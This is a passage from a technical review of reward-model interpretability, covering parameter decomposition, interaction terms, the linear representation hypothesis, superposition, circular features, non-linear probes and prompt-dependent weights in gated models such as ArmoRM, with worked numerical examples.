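Frozen attention causes a similar problem. In the earlier attention head example, the graph for the text with both features would show agreement contributing 2.7 to the reward through the head. It would show no contribution from "the user is right", because that feature only affects the attention weight, which the method treats as constant. In the graph for agreement with a wrong user, agreement would contribute 0.3 through the same connection. Comparing the graphs for all four versions reveals the combination. The comparison should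 include the error terms, as with sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic applied attribution graphs to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, so size alone does not rule out using them on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. But someone would need to train transcoders for the reward model or check that its base model's transcoders still fit. The check is needed because the base-model autoencoders in *SteerRM* fitted the reward models poorly beyond layer 9.

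### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders approximate the MLPs with different functions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to relate their latents to the weights that do the computation, or to predict what happens on unfamiliar text. They instead split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

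Each part reads the input along v_c and writes the result along u_c. A second network estimates which parts matter for each token. Training favors parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering at once. It also favors keeping the output the same when any combination of unimportant parts is weakened or removed.

Testing combinations is necessary because two parts may supply the same information, in which case removing either one alone changes nothing but removing both does. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used an earlier version of the method that removed parts at random, and decomposed small toy models. When the later team tried random removal on language models, an adversarial search could find combinations whose removal gave worse-than-random results. Their new method trains against such a search. The search must use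 the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it finds systematic flaws and cannot exploit harmless noise in one text.

They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The parts in its attention layers typically spanned several heads, so testing one head at a time could split a single mechanism's effect into many small contributions. One pair, a query part and a key part, detects the word "it" together with a copula verb such as "is". The query part is active on some of these verbs, and its match with the key part completes the detector. Similarly, an attention layer in a reward model could detect agreement with a user who is right by matching a part that responds to the user's correctness with one that responds to agreement.

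Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply a related method to larger models, decomposing one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They train each weight part together with a feature of the internal state, and use the part only when the feature is active. The parts have to reproduce only the matrix's output, so training doesn't require running the rest of the network.

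To test whether the parts had recognisable meanings, the developers of a newer method gave a language model four texts that activated the same part and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Gemma, it succeeded 62% of the time with the newer method and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. This suggests that the older method does not scale well, although the comparison was not independent.

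Cao and colleagues also calculate an "interaction" score between parts, which is high when one part writes along a direction that another reads and both tend to be active on the same tokens. The score helps trace how later layers pass on a signal, but it does not measure conjunctive value, because two parts can have a high score even if every effect on the output is additive.

A part that is active only for a combination may not compute that combination. In Qwen, the matrix that was decomposed is the output matrix of an attention layer, which is linear and so cannot create a second difference. If one of its parts responds only to A and B together, either the combination was already present in the matrix's input or other parts offset the apparent interaction.

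### A reward model with an explicit interaction term

Instead of searching a finished network for interactions, a developer can include them in the reward formula. *Preference learning in shades of gray* defines the reward as

r = w · h + φ · f + ψ · (h ⊙ f)

where h is the network's representation of the text and f contains four measured features: length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. The paper describes the last term as an element-wise or bilinear interaction. An element-wise product would need h and f to have the same length, so the bilinear version must be the relevant one, with a weight ψ_ij for each pair of entries h_i and f_j. The direct weight of feature j is then

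φ_j + Σ_i ψ_ij h_i

For example, suppose h_i is 1 for medical questions and 0 otherwise, φ for length is 0.1, and the interaction weight is 0.3. One unit of length then adds 0.4 on medical questions and 0.1 on others, so the explicit term contributes a second difference of 0.3. The total value of length may differ from these amounts, because h is computed from the text and also changes when the response gets longer. The formula has no term for a pair of measured features, such as length and toxicity, so any interaction between them can only be represented through h.

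The paper compares ten models trained on HH-RLHF with and without the measured features. Adding the features raised the AUC of every model by 0.07 to 0.10. The table gives the results for the best model, which is based on DeBERTa.

| Input | AUC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
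| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and all four features | 0.84 | 83% |

These results suggest that the measured features help, but they don't show that the interaction term does. The paper never compares the full formula with a version that has φ but not ψ. It argues that interactions matter because all four features together improve the AUC more than any one of them, but additive features could produce the same result. The four separate gains add up to 0.16, more than the combined gain of 0.10, but this isn't evidence against interactions, since AUC is not an additive scale and the features may carry overlapping information.

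The paper also points out that the features differ little between preferred and rejected responses. For example, the average lengths are 956 and 940 characters, and about 72–73% of responses in each group contain refusals. It concludes that the features must help through their interactions, but a feature that hardly predicts preferences by itself can also help an additive model. If the text score is too high for long responses, a negative weight on length can correct it.

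### Circuit-Aware Reward Training

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes to find and strengthen the parts of a reward model that handle rare situations. This could matter for conjunctive value, because two common features may rarely occur together in the training data. Liu writes the reward as

R(x) = Σ_i w_i a_i(x) + ε(x)

where a_i is the activation of a circuit, a group of neurons that work together, and ε is the remainder. Since the circuits' contributions simply add up, any conjunctive value must arise inside a circuit or in the remainder.

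The proposed method first looks for neurons whose average activation differs between rare and common inputs. It groups neurons whose activations share more information on rare inputs into circuits, and uses patching to check that each circuit affects the reward. It then gives each circuit a vulnerability score, which is higher if the circuit responds inconsistently to similar inputs, strongly affects the reward when slightly changed, or is active on few rare inputs. Finally, it trains the reward model on new examples that activate the vulnerable circuits, penalises variation in their activations, gradually gives rare examples more weight, and combines several reward models.

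Liu reports no experiments. The claim that reward models have specialised circuits for rare preferences is a hypothesis based on research into how language models process rare tokens. Liu also gives an upper bound on the error for rare inputs, but does not prove it. The bound is higher when there are more specialised circuits and when they behave less like the circuits for common inputs.

Some steps would need changes before anyone could test them on preference data. The training formula compares each reward with a numerical target, which preference pairs don't provide. The text also describes high consistency as a sign of exploitable uncertainty, but in the vulnerability formula it counts as a sign of safety.

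The grouping step could miss neurons that contribute to a conjunctive value. If one neuron detects A, another detects B, and the two features occur independently, the neurons' activations share no information. The method would not group them, even if a later neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1) from both. The method could also group two neurons that combine nothing but share a lot of information because they respond to the same rare word. Adding the second difference to the search would distinguish these cases, but only if the researcher had already chosen A and B.

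## Features that are not single directions

Probes, sparse autoencoders and most of the neuron examples so far rely on each feature being one direction in the space of internal states. When a feature is not a single direction, the formula w_r · d can give the wrong value or miss the feature.

### Reading, changing and storing a feature

The linear representation hypothesis combines three claims. Let h be the internal state at some layer and f the strength of a feature in the response.

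- Linear reading: some vector q and constant c give q · h + c ≈ f.
- Linear change: adding a fixed vector v to the state of a response without the feature has the same effect on later layers as adding the feature to the text.
- One-direction storage: a feature of strength f always moves the state by f · d, with the same d for every response.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines linear change for on/off attributes in language models by requiring that adding the vector raise the probability of the attribute. Reward models allow a stricter test, because adding the vector should change the reward by exactly the feature's value. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* argues that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset, because the answer can differ with each.

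A feature can be linearly readable without being stored along one direction. Suppose that the final state has two entries, w_r = (0, 1), and a response can have one of three tones:

| Tone | Strength f | State | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Polite | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Effusive | 2 | (2, 0) | 0 |

The first entry of the state equals f, so the probe q = (1, 0) measures the strength exactly. But the step from neutral to polite is (1, 1) and the step from polite to effusive is (1, −1), so the two steps are at right angles. Adding q to the neutral state gives (1, 0), which has a reward of 0, while a real polite response has a reward of 1. A difference-of-means probe built from effusive and neutral responses would also give a value of 0. The mistake is using one direction for both steps. Because the head is linear, w_r still gives the exact value of each step taken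 separately, +1 and −1.

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong feature. The survey describes a transformer trained on Othello game records. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot compute that combination. Similarly, whether a response takes the correct side depends on both whether it agrees with the user and whether the user is right, so a reward model could represent those two features linearly without representing correctness linearly.

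### More features than dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than its state has dimensions. A state with d entries has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a toy model that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

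h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance. The rarer the features, the more of them the network stores in the same two dimensions, because overlapping features then rarely occur together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) supports this theoretically. If few features are active at once, a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, and later layers can still access them easily.

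Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Its supporters point to neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that such neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

A two-dimensional example shows how overlap affects measured values. Suppose feature A moves the state by a = (1, 0), feature B moves it by b = (0.6, 0.8), and w_r = (1, −2). Then A is worth +1 and B is worth −1.

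| | State | Probe along a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | −1 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |

The probe for A reads 0.6 when only B is present. If a researcher counts every reading above 0.5 as A, and the four cases are equally common, the responses counted as containing A have an average reward of (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0. The remaining case also has a reward of 0, so A appears to have a value of 0.

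The probe q = (1, −0.75) avoids the leakage because its output is 1 when A is present and 0 when A is absent, with or without B. The researcher can detect A with q but needs a to calculate A's value, because q is not the direction in which A moves the state, and w_r · q = 2.5 is not A's value. If a third feature shared the two dimensions, any probe for A would generally have some leakage from at least one of the other features.

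Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why these vectors are different kinds of object. A step such as a changes the state, while a probe such as w_r measures it. The distinction matters when a change of coordinates doesn't change the network's output. For example, doubling the second entry of the gain γ and halving the second entry of w_r leaves every reward unchanged. In the earlier length example, the step then changes from (3, 4) to (3, 8) and w_r from (1, −0.5) to (1, −0.25). The feature value stays 1.0, but the cosine between the two vectors falls from 0.18 to 0.11.

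By Yao and colleagues' criterion, a quantity that changes with the choice of coordinates describes those coordinates, not the model. Feature values calculated as w_r · δ meet this criterion, but the cosines in Nadaf's concept test do not.

### Leakage and conjunctive value

Linear leakage distorts the values of single features, but it does not create conjunctive value. In the table, the second difference is 1.6 − 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0 for the probe's readings and 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 0 for the rewards. A factorial test would therefore correctly find no interaction, even though the directions overlap.

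Overlap at an earlier layer can still lead to a real conjunctive value. Bereska and Gavves note that non-linear activation functions can correct some of the interference between features. For example, a neuron with activation ReLU(a · h − 0.6)/0.4 is 1 when only A is present and 0 when only B is present, so it correctly detects A when either feature appears alone. When both are present, its activation is 2.5. If each unit of activation adds one unit of reward, the conjunctive value is the second difference, 2.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.5.

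When a factorial test finds an unexpected interaction between two features that seldom occur together in the training data, the researcher should check whether their directions overlap at the layers below. Training had little reason to correct such an interaction, so it may have nothing to do with what the human judges preferred.

### Features that need several dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that do not reduce to separate directions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For instance, a two-dimensional "location" feature could be reducible because latitude and longitude may be independent.

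*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, then examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each formed a circle, in calendar order. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

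The researchers then tested whether models used the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. For each question, they moved the state to another day's or month's position on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. GPT-2 answered 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as by guessing, so a model can contain a circle that it can't use for this task.

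The autoencoder's plane was also more robust than one fitted directly to the questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, both planes made the model favour the new day, by average margins of 2.0 and 2.6 in its output scores. When Engels and colleagues used the same planes at layer 6, the margin was 2.3 for the autoencoder's plane and about zero for the fitted plane. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

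The circles also had a magnitude. The distance from the centre varied with a separate "intensity", so the overall shape was closer to a cone. If a reward model stored a feature this way, a linear head could produce conjunctive value. Suppose that the angle represents tone, with warm at 0° and cold at 180°, and the radius represents how strongly the response expresses it. With w_r pointing towards warm, the rewards might be:

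| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (radius 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Strong (radius 2) | 2 | −2 |

The second difference is −2 − 2 + 1 + 1 = −2. In the earlier case, a linear head could not create conjunctive value because each feature moved the state by a fixed step. Here, the step from mild to strong depends on the tone.

The survey also lists spirals for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. Small recurrent networks stored the position of a symbol in concentric layers, like an onion's. A reward model could not use the length of its whole final state in this way, because the normalisation removes it, but the length of one part relative to the rest would survive.

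Researchers disagree about how far these cases count against linearity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. It counts the circles as linear because each lies in a plane. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which also covers results from 2026, lists them among the counterexamples to the linear hypothesis. For feature values, this disagreement is mostly about terminology, since the single-direction formula does not work for a circle whether or not the circle is called linear.

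The survey lists no tests on reward models, and a search of preprints found no study that looked for circular, curved or magnitude-coded features in one. Results for language models may not carry over. Theory predicts linear structure in a language model's last layer because of how the model is trained to predict the next token, but reward models are trained differently. The survey also found that, in experiments, non-linear representations appeared most often in the last layer.

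The closest evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who removed one direction from the smallest Skywork model and found that a new linear classifier could still detect length. This does not prove that length needs several dimensions, because they removed the vector that the first classifier used to read length, which can leave part of a one-direction feature behind. In the superposition example, A has only one direction, but removing the direction of the accurate probe q only reduces A's step from (1, 0) to (0.36, 0.48). Their linear fix for sycophancy failed, but this does not prove that sycophancy needs several dimensions either, since wanted and unwanted agreement could share one direction.

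### Latents that split or absorb a feature

Engels and colleagues explain that a sparse autoencoder is likely to split a circular feature among many latents. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for most points on the circle. The penalty on active latents therefore favours a larger set spread around the circle, with each latent covering a small part of it. To measure the whole feature, a researcher can group latents with similar directions and add up their contributions, Σ z_i (w_r · d_i).

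Absorption affects a general feature when a more specific one implies it. Suppose refusing a dangerous request is worth 1.0 and giving a helpline number in the refusal adds 0.5. An autoencoder could use separate latents for "refusal" and "helpline", with both active when the refusal includes a number. It can use fewer active latents by including refusal in the helpline latent's direction, so that the refusal latent stays inactive on those responses.

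| Response | Refusal latent | Helpline latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a number | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Refusal with a number | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The totals are correct, but the helpline latent appears to be worth 1.5, even though including a helpline number adds only 0.5. If one in five refusals includes a helpline number, the refusal latent contributes an average of 0.8 across all refusals, not 1.0.

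*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists splitting and absorption as known failures of sparse autoencoders. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the refusal latent looks accurate whenever it is active. A researcher can detect absorption by collecting responses that clearly have the feature and checking how often the latent is inactive.

### Non-linear probes and maps

If features can be curved, non-linear methods seem the natural choice, but a flexible method may compute a feature that the network never computed. According to the survey, though, researchers who test only linear methods cannot rule out a better non-linear description.

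Suppose that the final state is (A, B), where A is "the response agrees" and B is "the user is right". The response takes the correct side when A = B. A small non-linear probe can classify all four combinations of A and B correctly, while a linear probe can classify at most three. A linear head on this state gives a reward with no second difference, so taking the correct side has no value beyond the separate effects of A and B. A non-linear probe at the final state can therefore find information that the linear head cannot use. Later blocks may use such information from earlier layers, but the researcher has to test whether they do.

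Interventions were supposed to solve this problem, because they change the state and measure the effect on the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that they do not solve it if the researcher may use any map. The method they examine works as follows:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an internal variable, such as "the user is right".
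2. A trained, reversible map converts the network's state into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable.
3. The researcher replaces those coordinates with the ones from another input, converts the state back, and runs the remaining layers.
4. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches what the algorithm predicts after the same replacement.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists for any network and any algorithm. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer gives different inputs different states, that every layer has states that lead to each possible output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Since every input has its own state, the map can in effect identify the input from its state and look up a state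 that produces the required output.

In one test, they trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the correct one of two names. Non-linear maps reached perfect scores on models with random weights. They could also fit the proposed algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learned the task. With a linear map, the score on the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

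The choice of map also affected where the variable appeared to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. Researchers using different kinds of map could therefore disagree about which layer of a reward model holds a feature. In practice, though, none of the maps worked for one of the three algorithms tested on this network, and its score stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that even their non-linear map was not flexible enough.

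One reply is to test the map on new data. An ordinary random split is not a strong enough test, because the maps in the main experiments worked on unseen examples. The map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. The equivalent for a reward model is to hold out whole subjects, or whole ways of expressing the feature, from the training data.

Another reply is to limit the map or account for its complexity. Researchers have compared probes with versions trained on arbitrary labels, plotted accuracy against complexity, and measured how much information it takes to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say these proposals never settled the debate and recommend deciding case by case. Another useful control for a reward model is to fit the same map to an untrained copy, since a high score there cannot reflect learned values.

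*Parasite Features* (2026) proves that some linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the proposed variable, so restricting the map to linear functions is not a complete solution. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one of the paper's tests, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, if researchers check for such false pathways.

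The circle experiments suggest a compromise. Engels and colleagues looked for a circle in a two-dimensional plane instead of a single direction. This restricts the map far more than an arbitrary non-linear function does, and it makes the testable prediction that neighbouring days are neighbours on the circle. Consistent with this, "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday in Mistral than "very early on Monday" did.

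### Signs that one direction is not enough

Several observations should make a researcher doubt a one-direction description, but each has another possible cause.

| Sign | Other cause to rule out |
|---|---|
| A new linear classifier still detects the feature after removal of its difference-of-means direction | The pairs also differ in another feature |
| The steps from weak to medium and from medium to strong point in different directions | Noise from too few pairs |
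| Many latents with similar directions each cover part of the feature's range | A large dictionary has split a simple feature |
| Adding the direction to the state changes the reward by a different amount than adding the feature to the text | The text edit changed something else, or the added vector is too long |
| A non-linear probe detects the feature better than a linear one on new subjects | The probe computes the feature from others |

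Comparing steps is the easiest way to start, because it needs only three versions of each response, with the feature weak, medium or strong. To check whether noise explains a difference between the steps, the researcher can split the prompts in half and measure the same step in each half. If the two estimates of the weak-to-medium step have a cosine of 0.95, but that step and the medium-to-strong step have a cosine of 0.3, noise is an unlikely explanation. The researcher can then describe the feature with two directions, and add a third only if it improves predictions of the reward on new prompts.

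## Feature weights that change with the prompt or with learning

Even a feature that occupies a single direction can be worth different amounts on different prompts. In the agreement example, where A is "the response agrees with the user" and B is "the user is right", this formula gives all four rewards:

r = 1 − 0.6A − 0.8B + 2.4AB = (1 − 0.8B) + (−0.6 + 2.4B) A

The first bracket depends only on the prompt. The second is the effective weight of agreement, which is −0.6 when the user is wrong and +1.8 when the user is right. The conjunctive value, 2.4, is the difference between these two weights.

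More generally, suppose that for any one prompt x the reward is linear in the response features f_i(y):

r(x, y) = c(x) + Σ_i β_i(x) f_i(y)

Here β_i(x) is the effective weight of feature i for prompt x. Switching on a prompt feature changes β_i(x) by the conjunctive value of that prompt feature and feature i. A conjunctive value between a prompt feature and a response feature is therefore the same as a weight that changes with the prompt.

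This doesn't hold when both features belong to the response. In the hedging example, hedging raised the score of an incorrect answer by 0.2 and lowered the score of a correct answer to the same question by 0.8. A weight that depends only on the prompt can't express both effects.

### ArmoRM's objectives and gate

If a reward model has weights that change with the prompt, it usually computes them inside its layers. ArmoRM computes them in a separate network, which makes it the clearest case to study. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM in two stages, which they describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

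They started from an existing Llama 3 8B reward model trained on preference pairs and kept its layers fixed. They then fitted a linear layer that uses the final state h to predict ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety, verbosity and code readability. The ratings came from eight datasets and were each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each objective i has its own weight vector w_i and score r_i = w_i · h.

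In the second stage, Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained a gate, a small network with three hidden layers. It takes the internal state at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights g_i(x) that add up to 1. Every response to the same prompt therefore gets the same weights. The researchers wanted safety to count heavily on prompts that could easily lead to unsafe responses, and much less on mathematics problems.

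Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, and a gate without negative weights could not cancel this. So they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score r_v from each objective:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_v

They chose each λ_i to make the rank correlation between r_i′ and r_v zero on UltraFeedback, one of the rating datasets. The final reward is R = Σ_i g_i(x) r_i′. Substituting the formulas for the scores gives

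R = w_eff(x) · h, with w_eff(x) = Σ_i g_i(x) (w_i − λ_i w_v)

The vector w_eff(x) is the effective direction for prompt x. The gate is non-linear, but its output is constant for any one prompt. With the prompt fixed, the head is therefore linear, and w_eff(x) can replace w_r in the earlier formulas.

Suppose the final state has two entries and there are two objectives, helpfulness with direction (1, 0) and safety with direction (0, 1). Refusing to answer moves the state by (−1, 1). Verbosity has direction (0.5, −0.5), so a refusal lowers the verbosity score by 1. Let λ be 0.4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety.

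| | Programming question | Request for help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weights (helpfulness, safety) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Direction before the correction | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Value of refusing before the correction | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Effective direction | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.16, 0.84) |
| Value of refusing | −0.44 | +0.68 |

The conjunctive value of "dangerous request" and "refusal" is 0.68 + 0.44 = 1.12. The correction also changes with the prompt. It adds 0.36 to the value of refusing the programming question, where the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9, but only 0.08 to the value of refusing the weapon request.

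If a researcher replaces the gate with a plain average of the two objectives, the direction is (0.5, 0.5) and refusing is worth 0 on both prompts. Averaging removes all of the conjunctive value and gives the wrong value for refusing on each prompt.

Nadaf's library makes this replacement by default, but it can also return all 19 vectors. Nadaf notes that any single direction would be misleading because the gate depends on the prompt. The mean also omits the verbosity correction. Verbosity is one of the 19 objectives, so the mean gives it a weight of +1/19, although the actual model mostly subtracts it.

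Averaging can by itself produce small cosines with the mean direction. In the example, refusal has a cosine of 0 with the mean direction, but −0.40 with the effective direction for the programming question and +0.56 with the one for the weapon prompt. This casts doubt on Nadaf's inference that ArmoRM's reward does not align cleanly with any single concept. Nadaf based it on the cosines between six concept vectors and the mean direction, which ran from −0.052 to 0.080, much smaller than in Skywork. Recording the gate's output for each prompt and computing w_eff(x) would show whether the reward aligns with a concept on individual prompts, and would take almost no extra computation.

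Scaling during training can explain ArmoRM's small rewards. To train the gate, Wang, Xiong and colleagues multiplied the reward R by a learned factor, initially 100, before converting reward gaps to probabilities. If the factor stayed near 100, the average gap of 0.08 that Nadaf measured on helpfulness pairs corresponds to 8 units of log-odds, close to Skywork's 6.4.

### What the gate does not control

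The verbosity correction guarantees only that each objective, taken separately, has zero correlation with verbosity over the whole of UltraFeedback. Suppose the corrected helpfulness score rises with verbosity on programming questions and falls with it on all others, so that the two trends cancel. If the gate gives weight to helpfulness mainly on programming questions, the final reward will rise with verbosity again.

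The gate is also not the only possible source of prompt-dependent values. The layers below it process the prompt and the response together, so the step δ that a feature makes in the final state can differ between prompts as well. For two prompts with effective directions w₁ and w₂ and steps δ₁ and δ₂, the change in value splits exactly into two parts:

w₂ · δ₂ − w₁ · δ₁ = (w₂ − w₁) · (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + (w₁ + w₂)/2 · (δ₂ − δ₁)

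The first part comes from the gate and the second from the lower layers. If refusing the weapon request moved the state by (−1, 2) instead of (−1, 1), its value would be 1.52, which is 1.96 more than for the programming question. The gate would account for 1.40 of this difference and the lower layers for 0.56.

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the ordinary reward model that supplied its layers scored 83.6. The largest gains were in reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat (from 65.1 to 76.8). Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit the whole design, including the gate, for the gains. They do not report results for a version with the same 19 objectives and fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from weights that change with the prompt.

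### Which prompts an expert receives and how it judges them

ArmoRM's objectives have names because people or language models rated responses on them. Other gated reward models learn their parts from preference pairs alone. These parts are called experts, and the gate is called a router:

r(x, y) = Σ_k π_k(x) r_k(x, y)

where π_k(x) is the router's weight for expert k and r_k is that expert's score. Since nobody has named the experts, a researcher has to work out what each one does. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) described each expert by the examples that had the highest router weights. It also recognised the risk that a router may track the statistics of the input while the experts have no distinct roles.

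Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, point out that the router's weight depends only on the prompt. A high weight shows that an expert receives cooking questions, for example, but not whether it favours short recipes or long ones. They replace it with the contribution contrast:

Δc_k = π_k(x) [r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂)]

This is the amount that expert k adds to the reward gap between two responses. Here are three pairs as one expert might score them:

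| Pair | Router weight | Difference in expert's score | Contribution contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −1.2 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

Only pair 2 shows the expert affecting a comparison. Ranking by router weight would select pair 1, where the expert gives the two responses nearly the same score, and ranking by score difference would select pair 3, where the expert has almost no influence.

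The reward model had 20 linear experts on top of a fixed 3-billion-parameter reward model. The training objective was changed to encourage few large contrasts per pair, even use of the experts, and experts that contribute on different pairs. For each expert, a language model described the pattern common to the ten pairs with the largest contrasts.

Many of the resulting descriptions combine a kind of prompt with a property of the response, such as "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps". This may be a conjunctive value. To confirm it, a researcher would have to show that citations add more to the reward on legal questions than on others. The descriptions also overlap. On 700K, one of the two datasets, three of the 20 experts shared the description "Exact adherence to output-format constraints".

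The table compares this method with the earlier one, which trained and described its experts by router weights.

| | 700K, router weights | 700K, contrasts | Reddit, router weights | Reddit, contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of descriptions to new pairs (rank correlation) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Expert prefers the same response as the whole model | 87.9% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 92.9% |
| Removing the expert reverses the preference | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
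| Accuracy of the reward model | 84.4% | 83.6% | 70.4% | 68.6% |

The second and third rows cover each expert's top-ranked pairs. Five human annotators also rated the contrast-based descriptions and example sets highest on Reddit.

The descriptions fit new pairs better, but accuracy is slightly lower. The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because an expert's contribution to a reward gap, when large, will usually have the same sign as the total gap. In one version without the extra training terms, all the experts learned nearly the same direction. Agreement was 99.8%, but removing an expert reversed only 0.02% of preferences.

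The removal test measures influence more directly, and the new method does not do best on it. Wang, Mu and colleagues used the same trained model on Reddit for all three ways of choosing pairs. Removing the expert reversed 8.3% of preferences for pairs chosen by router weight, 7.5% for those chosen by score difference and 7.9% for those chosen by contrast. Even on pairs meant to define an expert, the preference usually stayed the same when only the other 19 experts were used.

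Preference data also do not determine how a model should divide its reward among experts, because almost equally accurate models can have experts with quite different roles. When Wang, Mu and colleagues tried 12 settings of the extra training terms on Reddit, the reward models' accuracy stayed between 70.1% and 71.4%, while the share of preferences reversed by removing an expert ranged from 0% to 10%.

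The training formula averages the experts' preference probabilities, whereas the final reward averages their scores, so a contribution contrast in such a model should not be read as log-odds. For example, if two experts have equal weight and give reward gaps of +10 and −1, the average probability is 0.63, but the average gap is 4.5, which would normally correspond to a probability of 0.99.

*Beyond Routing Weights* also argues that reward models built on sparse autoencoders are less flexible because each latent usually has one fixed weight. But fixed weights can still produce prompt-dependent values if some latents are active only for a combination of features, as in the agreement example with three latents.

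### Estimating effective weights without a gate

Skywork and most other reward models have no gate to inspect, but we can estimate a feature's effective weight from the gradient G of the reward at an earlier layer. If the feature moves the state at that layer by d, its effective weight for one prompt and response is roughly G · d. At the final state, the gradient equals w_r for every prompt, so it can't be used to detect changes in the weight.

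Gradients measure only small changes, and this can give the wrong sign. The section on locating components described two networks that give the same four rewards in the agreement example:

r = 1 − 0.6A − 0.8B + 2.4 ReLU(A + B − 1)

r = 1 + 1.8A − 0.8B − 2.4 ReLU(A − B)

Suppose the internal signal for "the user is right" is 0.9 and the response disagrees, so A = 0. The gradient with respect to A is −0.6 in the first network and +1.8 in the second, but raising A from 0 to 1 adds 1.56 in both. Averaging the gradient over that range corrects the error, as it did for sparse autoencoder latents.

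The other common approach is to sort the prompts into types and fit a separate regression for each. The fit has to remove each prompt's free reward level, for example by subtracting the prompt's average from the rewards and from every feature. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) centred their features this way in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* to study how 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses in conversations with 21 language models.

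Separate fits can suggest that a weight changes when it does not:

- Length may go along with useful detail more often on some prompts than on others. Take the earlier values of −0.5 for length and +1.0 for detail, the same on every prompt. If long answers contain detail 80 percentage points more often than short ones on mathematics prompts, but only 20 points more often in casual chat, a fit that omits detail gives length a weight of +0.3 on mathematics and −0.3 in chat.
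- The value of a feature may level off. If the reward rises with the logarithm of length, an extra word is worth ten times as much in a 50-word answer as in a 500-word one. Prompt types with different typical lengths will then have different fitted weights, although one formula covers them all.
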